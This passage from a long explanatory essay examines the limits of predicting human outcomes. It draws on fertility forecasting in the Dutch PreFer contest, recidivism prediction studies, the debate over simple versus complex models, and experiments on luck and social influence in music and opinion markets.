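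Sivak and colleagues made a more informative comparison by testing both models on the same people, the survey's holdout members. The survey model did better, with a Brier score of 0.09 against 0.12 for the register model, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Predicting the average rate of 22% for everyone would have scored about 0.17. The survey model had one advantage unrelated to its questions, because it was trained on people from the same panel as the test cases, and people who stay in a panel may differ from everyone else.

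The panel's most valuable questions simply asked people whether they expected to have more children and, if so, within how many years. A model using only these answers, which included current pregnancy as an option, had an F1 of 0.64, and only 38% of the submissions beat it. Sivak and colleagues also tested models without any of the questions about intentions, leaving thousands of other answers available. The winning model's score dropped from 0.76 to 0.65, and the score of a model that used all the recent survey variables dropped from 0.71 to 0.54.

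A couple's decision to start trying for a baby next spring leaves little trace in tax and housing records, so even a better algorithm would struggle to find it there, but an interviewer can ask them about it. The error from not knowing their plans is therefore irreducible when predicting from those records but easily reduced when predicting from interviews.

### Do more cases help?

The Challenge left open whether its teams failed because they had too few families for so many variables. PreFer provides much better evidence on this. Sivak and colleagues retrained the winning register model on random samples of different sizes and scored each version on the same holdout data. With about as many cases as the survey had, the model's F1 was 0.50. The score rose with more cases, but the gains became marginal beyond about 100,000, and it reached only 0.59 with the full 4 million.

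Most of that model's remaining error is therefore not due to a shortage of cases. The evidence is weaker for models in general. A model limited to 100 variables has less to learn than one that uses every dated event in a life, so it should reach its plateau sooner. The transformer used long event histories and scored no higher, which suggests that the plateau is not due only to the choice of variables. But this is one model, and a larger one might make better use of data on so many people.

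The survey model's score also levelled off beyond about 1,000 cases. But the curve ends at 1,688 cases, so it doesn't show how the model would score with a survey of 50,000 people. Such a survey, though expensive, would probably be the best way to test whether detailed questions and large samples work better together.

Sivak and colleagues came closest to this by adding the register model's predicted probabilities to the survey model, which raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68. To find out why, they restricted the register model to variables that the survey also had. Training it on 500,000 people then brought no improvement, but training it on all 4 million raised the survey model's F1 to 0.65. Adding the other register variables raised it to 0.68. This suggests that both very large samples and new information helped, but the holdout data included only 395 people, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03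 could easily be due to chance.

### How much of the error is biological chance?

Researchers can rarely determine how accurate a perfect forecaster would be. Births are a partial exception, because medical researchers have measured how often couples conceive and how often pregnancies end in a live birth. Sivak and colleagues used these measurements to simulate a predictive ceiling, the best accuracy attainable under stated assumptions about information and chance.

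They started with 1,231 women from the survey whose age, partnership status and intentions they knew, and drew from them repeatedly to create an artificial population. In the simulation, a woman with a partner who wanted a child within three years began trying at once and kept trying. Her monthly chance of conceiving depended on her age and a randomly drawn level of fertility. The chance that a pregnancy ended in a live birth also depended on her age. Women without partners had no children, and women who had partners but did not want a child had one only if the simulation randomly assigned them a contraceptive failure.

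The researchers then fitted a model to part of this artificial population, using only age, partnership and intentions, and scored it on the rest. Only those three factors and chance affected births in the simulation, so the model's errors came from chance and its F1 score is the ceiling.

The estimated ceiling on prediction depends heavily on the share of births that result from contraceptive failure. About 17% of Dutch births are unplanned, but many of those may follow from not using contraception, which is partly predictable. Sivak and colleagues therefore tried shares from 1% to 17%. As the share rose, the ceiling fell from 0.96 to 0.88 for the registers and from 0.94 to 0.86 for the survey.

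Simple arithmetic explains these numbers. If 17% of births are unplanned, then for every 100 planned births there are about 20 unplanned ones (100 × 0.17 ÷ 0.83), to women chosen at random. No model can identify those women, so a model can find at most about 100 of the 120 births, a recall of 83%. Precision in the survey simulation was 91%, because some women who tried for three years had no baby. Together these give an F1 of about 0.87, close to the simulated 0.86. If only 1% of births are unplanned, there is about one for every 100 planned births, recall is 98%, and F1 rises to 0.94.

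Chance in the month of conception matters little to this ceiling because the prediction covers three years. Suppose a couple has a 20% chance of conceiving each month. They must conceive within the first 27 months for the baby to arrive within 36, and they have only about a 0.2% chance (0.8²⁷) of failing to do so. A couple with a 5% monthly chance fails 25% of the time. If the task were to predict births within one year, the first couple would have only about three months to conceive and would fail about half the time. The ceiling would then be much lower, even though the forecast would cover a shorter period.

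### What lies between the best score and the ceiling

The best survey model had an F1 score of 0.76, against a ceiling of 0.86 to 0.94, so the simulated chance accounts for roughly 25% to 58% of its distance from a perfect score. For the register model, the share is about 9% to 29%. These proportions are rough because F1 can't be split exactly into separate sources of error, but most of the register model's error clearly comes from something other than the simulated chance.

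The true limit for any forecaster working from 2020 data is probably lower than the simulation's ceiling, so not all of the remainder is room for improvement. The simulation assumes that people know what they want, never change their minds, keep their partners and act on their plans immediately. In fact, couples separate, lose jobs, fall ill or decide to wait, and single people meet someone. The ceiling leaves out all of these events, and a forecaster in 2020 could have foreseen only some of them.

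In the survey simulation, where intentions were fixed, a model using intentions, age and partnership found between 83% and 98% of births, and about 91% of those it flagged had a child. Among real people, the model based on stated intentions alone found 55%, and 76% of those it flagged had a child. Much of the difference must come from people whose plans were unclear, changed or failed for reasons other than biology. The main open question about the gap is whether better information could predict those changes, and it cannot be answered from PreFer.

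The ceiling could also be too low, because the simulation treats as chance some things that better data could help predict. It draws each woman's level of fertility at random, but that level is a lasting trait that medical tests, genetic data or records of past attempts to conceive might partly reveal. The same is true of the risk of miscarriage, and a forecaster who knew how a couple used contraception could partly predict contraceptive failures. Sivak and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that removing the rest of the uncertainty would require data on individual cycles and on events inside cells, which will probably never be available for whole populations.

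The simulation gives a rough estimate of part of the practical limit, one of the three limits introduced earlier. It does not show that births are random in principle, as radioactive decay seems to be. A forecaster who could measure every cell might do much better, but would have to take those measurements, and most of the events relevant to pregnancies that begin two years later would not have happened yet.

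### Writing lives as biographies

The language model in PreFer came from a project at Princeton that turns records into plain text. *The Book of Life approach* (Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the example of a man called James, who lives with his parents in Amsterdam, moves alone to Leeuwarden, and returns after a few months to live with Lisa. This story is easy to follow but awkward to fit into one row of a table, especially if the row must also include Lisa's history. A language model can process the story as written. It has also learned a good deal about social life from other text, so it doesn't have to learn what moving in with a partner tends to mean from the records alone.

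Verhagen and colleagues wrote more than 100 million such books, each about three pages long, for 4 million people. They acknowledge that there is still little evidence that the method works, and that records omit illegal behaviour and people's subjective experiences. In the Princeton AI Lab's *The Book of Life*, Salganik describes the long-term hope of giving a model a person's full medical and social history and having it generate what comes next.

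The first results fall well short of that. *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, by Satish, Hafner and colleagues, reports that their model predicted births better than a simple demographic benchmark, and improved when they added predictions from a tree-based model to the books. The version that scored 0.57 in PreFer had such a prediction written into each book as a short phrase. According to Sivak and colleagues, the team attributes the score mainly to that phrase, and the model did worse without it in the team's own tests. Another submission put the winning model's probabilities into the books and scored 0.50. Those probabilities alone scored 0.59, so the language model must have lost some of the information it received.

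These results are weak evidence about what language models could eventually do. The team used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model by current standards, and the secure computing environment limited its computing time and the length of the books. Nobody in the contest gave a leading model the full history of each person. The results do show that turning records into text is not enough by itself to produce a large improvement.

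### A language model trained on a German panel

*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result from Germany. It trained a language model with 24 billion parameters on data from about 65,000 members of a long-running household panel. It described each life as a list of events, such as finishing school, changing jobs, marrying or receiving a diagnosis. It then cut the list at a random point and had the model predict the next event.

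| Next-event prediction | LifeSentence | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct type of event | 61.6% | 58.2% |
| Correct type and correct age | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Death correctly predicted as the next event | 29.8% | 10.3% |

Most of the improvement is in timing. When LifeSentence predicted the right event, it also predicted the right age 57% of the time, compared with 26% for the trees. It was only about three percentage points better at predicting the event itself. The model was trained on data from far fewer people than life2vec, so the result supports the view that a language model's general knowledge can partly make up for a small sample.

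But the task is very different from predicting births in a fixed period. The model chooses among about 20 types of event, and some follow others almost automatically, as the end of military service follows its start. The score also covers only the next recorded event, regardless of when it happens. When Liu and colleagues gave the model a future event and had it predict when the event would happen, its average error was 4.2 years. The figure for deaths covers only people whose next event was in fact death, so it does not show how many false alarms the model would raise in the general population.

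Liu and colleagues also had the model put the shuffled events of people's lives back in order without dates, and it ordered more than 90% of pairs of events correctly. That task depends on patterns in how lives usually go, such as school coming before retirement. A model can capture many such patterns and still be unable to predict which of two similar people will divorce.

None of these models has exceeded a claimed ceiling on a comparable task. life2vec was not tested on the Fragile Families Challenge outcomes. LifeSentence clearly beat older methods at predicting the next event, but Liu and colleagues did not estimate how accurate a perfect forecaster would be, so its scores could be close to the limit or far below it. PreFer has both a shared task and an estimated ceiling, and the sequence models tested there scored slightly below boosted trees and far below the ceiling. Because the Dutch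 registers grow every year, Sivak and colleagues propose repeating the contest on new cohorts, where stronger language models could be tested on the same task.

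## Why do simple models so often match complex ones?

A four-variable regression came close to the winners of the Fragile Families Challenge, and across 484 outcomes the best of thousands of models typically beat a one-variable regression by an R-squared of only 0.01. Such small gaps could be signs of a ceiling on prediction, because if a far more powerful method does little better, the data may contain little more to find. The prediction of reoffending is a good test of this idea because researchers have compared people, short formulas and complex models on the same cases.

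### Predicting who will be arrested again

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared it with 400 people recruited online. Each person read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave only sex, age, current charge and previous adult and juvenile offences. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. About 48% of these defendants were arrested again, so answering "no" every time would have been right 52% of the time.

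Dressel and Farid also fitted a logistic regression on seven facts about each defendant. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, it was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. Their regression on just age and number of previous convictions did equally well, at about 67%.

COMPAS collects 137 items, but Equivant, the company that sells it, replied that its risk score uses only six of them. The two-variable model may therefore have matched another fairly simple model. Dressel and Farid also made a cleaner comparison, in which they gave a flexible nonlinear model the same seven facts as the logistic regression. The nonlinear model did no better.

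Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the original experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. After every guess, participants learned whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and four sets of cases, and withheld this feedback from some of them. In Broward County, they found:

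| Share of correct yes/no predictions | Any new arrest (48% of cases) | Arrest for violent crime (11% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| People, with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People, without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 68% | 89% |

People overestimated the risk of violent crime even though the researchers repeatedly told them how rare it was. The algorithms were 89% accurate, but predicting that nobody will be arrested is just as accurate.

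Lin and colleagues therefore also tested how well each method ranked people by risk. In one set of cases from a southwestern state, 9% of people went back to prison. With ten extra facts about things like work and drug use, participants placed 58% of those who went back in the riskier half of their rankings, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. A logistic regression placed 80% of them in its riskier half.

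The extra facts improved the regression's ranking but hardly changed its yes/no accuracy. Almost nobody's risk exceeded 50%, so the best yes/no answer was nearly always "no", with or without the extra facts. Dressel and Farid measured their models by yes/no accuracy, so the tie they found may be partly due to a measure too coarse to detect an improvement. The algorithms that beat people in the reply by Lin and colleagues were themselves simple, so the reply does not show that complex models beat simple ones.

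### A contest with 25,000 parolees

The National Institute of Justice, a research agency of the US Justice Department, ran a larger test in 2021. Its Recidivism Forecasting Challenge used records of more than 25,000 people released on parole in Georgia. Teams received the outcomes for about 18,000 of them. For the other 7,807, they had to estimate the probability that each person would be arrested for a new crime in the first year, then in the second and third years for those not yet arrested.

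White, Applegarth and colleagues (2022), in *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, compared the winners with simple averages for groups defined by age, race and sex. These are the scores for men, who made up 88% of the holdout cases:

| Brier score, men | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate for everyone | 0.2148 | 0.1879 | 0.1641 |
| Best demographic averages | 0.2100 | 0.1865 | 0.1616 |
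| Fourth-placed small team | 0.1922 | 0.1685 | 0.1534 |
| Best entry | 0.1900 | 0.1542 | 0.1463 |

By these figures, the best entries had an R-squared of about 0.12, 0.18 and 0.11. They clearly beat the demographic averages, which did not account for criminal history, but most of the error remained.

In *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports*, White, Rief and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 winning reports. They found that 17 teams used decision trees, 10 used neural networks and 7 used regression, often in combination. They concluded that simpler models did practically as well as complex ones. One prizewinning paper listed by the National Institute of Justice relied on lasso regression, a linear method that drops weak variables.

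This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the review compared prizewinners with one another. Prizewinners are bound to have similar scores, and comparing only them cannot show how many simple models did badly. The second year is also an exception, since the best entry for men had 8.5% less error than the weakest prizewinner.

Even that lead may not reflect better forecasting. From the second year on, teams could use data on parolees' jobs and drug tests, and most of the winning teams that ranked their variables put employment among the most important. But the organisers had averaged these data over all three years of supervision, including the period the teams were forecasting. If a man was arrested in March and lost his job in April, his low employment figure would partly be a result of the arrest.

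### Meehl, Dawes and equal weights

Psychologists noticed that simple formulas could predict well long before machine learning. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies that compared expert judgement with statistical formulas in predicting outcomes such as parole violations and success in training. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them.

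Robyn Dawes went further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Regression estimates the best weight for each variable from past cases. Dawes instead put the variables on a common scale and added them up with equal weights. On new cases, these sums often predicted about as well as regression and better than experts. Experts were still needed to choose the variables and to know whether each one raises or lowers the forecast. Researchers later found that simple models also came close to the accuracy of prediction markets for sport and film.

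Equal weights work because the variables usually overlap. Suppose two variables on a common scale have a correlation of ρ, and the best weights for them are a and b. Equal weights then keep this share of the best formula's R-squared:

(a + b)²(1 + ρ) ÷ [2(a² + b² + 2abρ)]

If the best weighting gives one variable twice the weight of another and their correlation is 0.5, equal weights keep 96% of the R-squared, so an R-squared of 0.20 falls only to 0.193. If the variables are uncorrelated, equal weights keep 90%. Records of previous arrests and convictions contain much of the same information, so a model's accuracy depends little on how it divides the weight between them, or whether it uses both.

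The variables may also summarise information that a complex model would otherwise have to extract from raw data. The number of previous convictions, for example, condenses a person's criminal history into one figure. Cantrell and colleagues suggest that flexible models may gain more from government registers than from surveys, partly because experts designed the survey questions to capture what matters.

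### Noise, small samples and bad measurements

Complex models gain their advantage by finding fine distinctions, but these improve predictions very little when outcomes are noisy. Suppose a group of parolees with a 45% rearrest rate consists of two equal halves, with rates of 40% and 50%. A model that tells them apart lowers the Brier score from 0.2475 to 0.2450, or by 1%. The distinction is also hard to find. With 50 past cases from each half, the estimated gap between the rates has a standard error of 10 percentage points, as large as the gap. A handful of cases would be enough to reveal the difference if everyone in one half were rearrested and nobody in the other.

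Small samples make this worse, because a flexible model must estimate more from the same cases. In an ordinary regression with n training cases, each additional coefficient raises the expected error on new cases by roughly 1/n of the irreducible error. Adding 100 coefficients therefore adds about 10% with 1,000 cases, but only 0.1% with 100,000. New variables are worth including only if they remove more error than this. Choosing among models is also error-prone in a small sample. For 31% of the outcomes that Cantrell and colleagues studied, the one-variable regression scored higher than the model their procedure selected, even though that regression was one of the candidates.

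Sample size is a less convincing explanation for the parole contest, which supplied 18,000 training cases. The quality of the outcome data may matter more, because the teams were predicting arrests, not crimes. Many people who commit crimes avoid arrest, and police arrest some people who have done nothing.

Using arrests to measure reoffending makes all models less accurate and the differences between good and mediocre ones harder to see. Suppose that police arrest 60% of parolees who commit a new crime and 10% of those who don't. Two groups with true reoffending rates of 20% and 60% would then have arrest rates of 20% and 40%. The gap between the groups halves, from 40 percentage points to 20. The reduction in squared error from telling them apart falls to a quarter of what it was, because it depends on the square of the gap.

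Bad measurement can also make predictions look better than they are. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, a model can use addresses to predict arrests without being any better at predicting crime.

### The argument from noise to simplicity

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues have developed a general theory of why simple models do well. It starts from the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many quite different models often fit the same data almost equally well. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon set as all the models of a given type whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. It shows that if this set is a large enough share of all models of that type, then under suitable assumptions it contains a simple one.

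In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova, Chen and colleagues explain why noise should make such sets large. Noise makes each model's error vary more from sample to sample, so a good fit to the training data is a poorer guide to performance on new cases. Analysts notice this when they test their models on held-out data, and switch to simpler types of model. Within a simpler type, a larger share of the models perform nearly as well as the best one, so it is more likely that an even simpler model will be good enough.

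Noise in recorded outcomes makes models look more alike. Suppose one model mispredicts 10% of cases and another 15%, and random errors then flip 20% of the recorded outcomes. The first model now appears wrong in 26% of cases (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) and the second in 29%. The gap shrinks from five percentage points to three, so detecting it takes more cases.

Semenova and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on real datasets, flipping up to a quarter of the outcomes. As they added noise, the number of near-best decision trees rose on average, and the trees that did best on separate data were shallower. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds.

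The theory does not imply that every simple model predicts well. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card, which allows for curves and short decision trees. For example, the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line cannot represent. The theory also assumes that simple models can approximate the good complex ones, which is false if the outcome depends on an intricate combination of facts.

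### What a tie can and cannot show

Rudin and her colleagues argue that noisy data allow simple models to do as well as complex ones. But equal performance does not show that noise is limiting prediction. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample: almost any method does well at recognising the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset with very little noise.

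Even where noise is the right explanation, it includes the effect of unrecorded facts. Rudin calls a problem noisy if the outcome is random given the recorded facts, so the error is irreducible only for a forecaster limited to those facts. Semenova and colleagues illustrate the randomness of reoffending by asking whether the person will get a new job. A parole officer might know that an employer has already made an offer. Without that fact, a two-variable regression and a neural network would make the same mistake about the same person, and their tie would not show how well a better-informed forecaster could do.

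When models are equally accurate, comparing their forecasts for individual cases can also help show whether they have reached the best accuracy the data allow. Suppose two models both have a Brier score of 0.20, but their probabilities for the same person typically differ by 20 percentage points. By the averaging formula given earlier, the average of their forecasts scores 0.19. The average uses no new information, so neither model can have reached the limit. Close agreement, as among the Fragile Families entries, doesn't show whether the models have reached it.

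Adding information is a more direct test, and models given more information have often outperformed simple ones. The ten extra facts improved the ranking produced by Lin and colleagues' regression. In the Dutch births contest, extra variables helped the winning register model achieve more than twice the demographic model's R-squared. In both cases, the simple model's score had been limited partly by the information it had.

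Complex models less often clearly outperform simple ones when given the same information, but they now seem to do so in predicting loan default. Credit scoring was long one of the best examples of the two performing about equally well. Rudin recounts how Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, found in work reported in 2001 that an additive scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Rudin concludes that very complex neural networks have made no progress on many noisy problems "because they can't".

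More recent results count against such a strong claim. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loans that borrowers had repaid or defaulted on. The newest foundation models for tables, in particular TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results. These are large neural networks that developers train in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. A bank then supplies its past loans and their outcomes along with the new applications, and the network produces probabilities of default without further training. The results mean that older methods had missed some usable information in the same data, though defaults may still be hard to predict, since a method can rank first on average by small margins.

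The gains were largest where samples were small or defaults rare, which is where one would expect simple models to do better. *TabPFN* (2025), an explanation written for statisticians, helps explain this by interpreting the network's predictions as approximate Bayesian inference, in which prior expectations fill in what the data leave uncertain. Using a simple model also means relying on a prior expectation that the true pattern is simple. Pretraining replaces that expectation with ones learned from many tables, so the network can be complex without having to learn everything from a few hundred loans. Complexity therefore reduces accuracy in small samples mainly when a model is trained from scratch.

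A natural next step would be to test TabPFN on life outcomes from a small survey, since Cantrell and colleagues have not yet tried it on their 484 outcomes. If it raised the scores substantially, that would suggest that part of the error the Fragile Families teams shared was learning error. If it did not, missing information and later events would become more likely explanations, and a shortage of training cases would become less likely.

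## Would the same songs and opinions win if history were run again?

Comparing models cannot show how much of their shared error comes from chance, because they may all lack the same facts. A more direct test would be to return the world to the day a song came out and let events unfold again, many times. If the song became a hit every time, its success must have followed from the conditions on that day, even if nobody had recorded them. If it became a hit in only some of the reruns, even a forecaster who knew the song and its audience perfectly could not have known whether it would succeed.

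Nobody can rerun history, but researchers can create several copies of a small artificial world, keep them apart and compare the results. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with a music website in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They concluded that there are inherent limits to how well anyone can predict success in such markets, "irrespective of how much skill or information one has".

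The copies in the experiment had the same songs and the same kind of visitors, but different individuals entered each one, in a different order. Someone who knew every visitor's tastes, readiness to copy others and time of arrival might have predicted each result. The differences between copies therefore measure the irreducible error for a forecaster who knows everything about the songs and the population except who will act when. Hardly any real forecaster could know that, so the experiment is evidence about the practical limit of prediction, not the limit in principle.

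### The Music Lab experiment

The website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site popular with American teenagers. Salganik and colleagues excluded bands that had toured widely, then showed the list to a student-radio DJ and a music editor, who recognised none of the bands or songs. Visitors listened to as many songs as they liked, rated each one, and could then download it for free.

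The site assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero. The team ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a list with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

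The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, the average gap in market share between two songs divided by twice the average share. It is 0 when all songs do equally well and close to 1 when one song gets every download. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give the figures:

| | Random grid | Ranked list |
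|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7,149 | 7,192 |
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient, independent condition | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

To measure unpredictability, the team compared the worlds with one another. With mᵢⱼ for the market share of song i in world j, the unpredictability of the song is:

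uᵢ = average of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k

This number also sets a lower limit on forecasting error. Suppose a song gets 2% of downloads in one world and 6% in another. Any single forecast will be off by at least 2 percentage points on average, because moving it closer to one result moves it further from the other. In general, a forecaster who cannot tell the worlds apart in advance has an average error of at least uᵢ/2.

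The worlds would have differed somewhat even without social influence. In the ranked-list version, the average song had only about 21 downloads per world, and a count that small typically varies by four or five through chance alone. To measure this chance variation, the researchers split the independent group in half at random 1,000 times and compared the halves each time. In both versions, the worlds differed significantly more than the halves did. Unpredictability was about 50% higher with the ranked list than with the grid, but this increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p of about 0.06).

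### How much quality mattered

Salganik and colleagues defined a song's quality as its market share in the independent condition, so "quality" here means appeal to this particular audience. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a 2007 New York Times Magazine article, Duncan Watts wrote that "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th for quality, came first in one world and 40th in another.

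Salganik and Watts also estimated how much a record company would gain from testing songs on an audience in advance. They predicted each song's share in a ranked-list world from its share in the independent condition. The errors for the 48 songs added up to 0.65, compared with 0.77 from assuming that every song would get an equal share, so the test removed only 16% of the error. A good forecaster could probably do better with the same information, because Salganik and Watts did not adjust their predictions for the ranked list, which reliably widened the gaps between popular and unpopular songs.

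In a third experiment, 2,930 older and more international participants used the ranked list. Inequality was about as high as before, but the worlds differed less from each other, and the advance test removed 38% of the error. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because these participants listened to twice as many songs, so they were less likely to miss good ones. A song's success in a world with one audience was almost useless for predicting its success in a world with the other, reducing the error by 2% in one direction and increasing it by 3% in the other.

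A song's average rank over the eight worlds was much more stable. The averages from the grid and ranked-list versions had a correlation of 0.93, because much of the luck cancels out over eight worlds. Outside the experiment, a song is released only once, so its luck doesn't cancel out.

### How early luck can fix the final shares

Sociologists call it cumulative advantage when success makes further success more likely. A standard model starts with an urn containing one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The balls represent past downloads of two equally good songs, and each draw represents a new listener who downloads the same song as a randomly chosen earlier listener.

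The first draw moves red's share from 50% to either 67% or 33%. The 1,000th draw moves red's share of an evenly split urn by only about 0.05 percentage points. The share therefore settles, but its final value depends mostly on the early draws. Before the first draw, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the first two draws are both red, red ends up with the majority seven times out of eight.

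A head start can represent a better song. If each urn starts with two red balls and one blue, red's final share averages 67% over many urns, but blue ends up with the majority in a quarter of them.

An urn's final mix can also be very hard to predict at first but soon become fairly easy to predict. At the start, with one ball of each colour, the best forecast of red's final share is 50%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. After ten draws, eight of them red, the forecast is 75% and the standard deviation is 12 points. After 100 draws, 75 of them red, the standard deviation is about 4 points.

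In real markets, early success may reflect talent rather than cause later success. In field experiments published in 2014, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and co-authors separated these possibilities by giving early successes to arbitrarily chosen recipients in four settings, including crowdfunding. The recipients then did better than people who had received nothing, though larger gifts brought little further benefit. According to *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (2025), the gifts multiplied later success rates by a factor that stayed mostly stable over time. The same paper describes a European grant competition in which applicants who scored just above the funding threshold later won money at about twice the rate of those just below it.

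The urn model predicts a stable multiplier. If the first draw is red, the expected number of future red draws is twice that of blue draws, and this expected ratio does not grow. Early luck can therefore have lasting effects without one side eventually taking everything.

### Do crowds correct their mistakes?

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested whether a fake early lead would help a song as much as a real one, using 12,207 new visitors to the music site. The researchers inverted the true rankings, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular, and so on. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the rankings as a whole did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs recovered.

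van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that such recoveries are normal. He reanalysed six earlier experiments, including Solomon Asch's famous studies of conformity, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. When everyone before them had given it, 37% of responses repeated it. When one person had broken ranks, only 9% did. A mistake that people copy so rarely will die out. In the Music Lab data, van de Rijt found that popularity was still moving towards quality when the trials ended.

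He then ran a longer experiment with seven choices between two options, such as two works of art. Some trials had 3,500 participants and began with the less appealing option falsely shown ahead by about 110 choices to 10. The more appealing option won every trial.

A simple model helps to explain why. Suppose a share a of people would choose an option if they knew nothing about other people's choices, x is the share who have chosen it so far, and w is the weight that people give to its popularity:

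chance that the next person chooses it = (1 − w)a + wx

In van de Rijt's example, 15% of people would choose an option independently, but by chance 95% of the early choosers pick it. If later people weigh their own taste and the option's popularity equally, 55% of them choose it. This lowers the option's share, so popularity influences the next people less, and the share keeps falling towards 15%. In this model, an early lead lasts forever only if people ignore their own taste (w = 1), as in the urn.

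But the correction may be too slow to matter. In the model, the average gap between x and a shrinks in proportion to n^−(1−w), where n is the number of choices so far. If w is 0.5, halving the gap takes four times as many choices. If w is 0.9, it takes about 1,000 times as many, so a song with 1,000 downloads would need about a million, and listeners might well have lost interest by then. Quality could therefore determine popularity in the long run but still be a poor predictor of this year's hits. Slow correction may also explain why Salganik and colleagues saw unpredictability level off in the same kind of data in which van de Rijt saw continuing recovery.

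### Which party will support which policy?

Political opinions could depend on early luck in the same way. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) asked 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with statements on 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. They had tested the statements beforehand to find ones on which the parties disagreed little. In eight worlds, participants saw which party's members had so far been more likely to agree with a statement, but not by how much. In two independent worlds, they saw nothing about earlier answers.

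About half of the participants took a plain survey. The gap between the parties was more than twice as large in the influence worlds as in the independent worlds, but its direction was hard to predict. In one world, most Democrats supported a statement about student character and most Republicans opposed it, while in four other worlds the parties took the opposite sides. Macy and colleagues report such reversals on 13 of the 20 issues. Between pairs of influence worlds, the party more likely to agree differed 49% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

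The first ten people to answer had a large effect. The gap between the parties among those ten had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later, accounting for about 45% of the variation. The gap in the independent worlds was a much weaker predictor. The paper reports its correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another, which would account for 3% or 18% of the variation. Either way, a forecaster would have learned more from the ten early answers than from an independent poll of 463 people.

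Which opinions went together also differed between worlds. People who agreed with a statement on foreign taxes were more likely to agree with each of seven other statements in some worlds, and less likely to in others. A commentator who saw only one of these worlds could easily have invented an ideology to explain the pattern.

The other participants played a game in which they could win $100 by predicting which party was more likely to agree. They also had to choose an explanation for the parties' positions before giving their own opinion. Macy and colleagues expected this to strengthen social influence, but it weakened it, probably by drawing attention to the content of the statements. In this version, the results correlated more strongly with those of the independent worlds (0.69) than with the responses of the first ten people (0.42).

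### When an early lead locks in

Van de Rijt's crowds always corrected themselves, while those in the political survey showed no sign of doing so. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues attribute this difference to how people respond to a narrow lead in *The marginal majority effect* (2026). Survey participants saw only which party was ahead, so a lead of one percentage point influenced them as much as a lead of fifty. The chance that someone chooses an option can therefore jump as soon as that option overtakes its rival.

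The size of this jump is M, the marginal majority effect. The difference in appeal is d, the gap between the two options' chances of being chosen when they are equally popular. For the less appealing option, the chance just after it takes the lead is:

(1 − d + M) ÷ 2

This is above one half whenever M is greater than d, and Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that the less appealing option can then keep its majority for good. If M is 0.2 and d is 0.1, for example, 55% of people choose the less appealing option once it is narrowly ahead, which is enough to sustain its lead. By their formula, the less appealing option has at least a 13% chance of winning in the long run. Its majority can stay small, because neither option has to take the whole market.

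They tested this on more than 50 questions from three experiments, including van de Rijt's and the political survey. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one world for 28 of the 29 questions where M was greater than d, but for only 5 of the 26 where it was not. The match is close partly because they estimated M and d from the same data they used for the test. When they used separate data, the support was only moderate.

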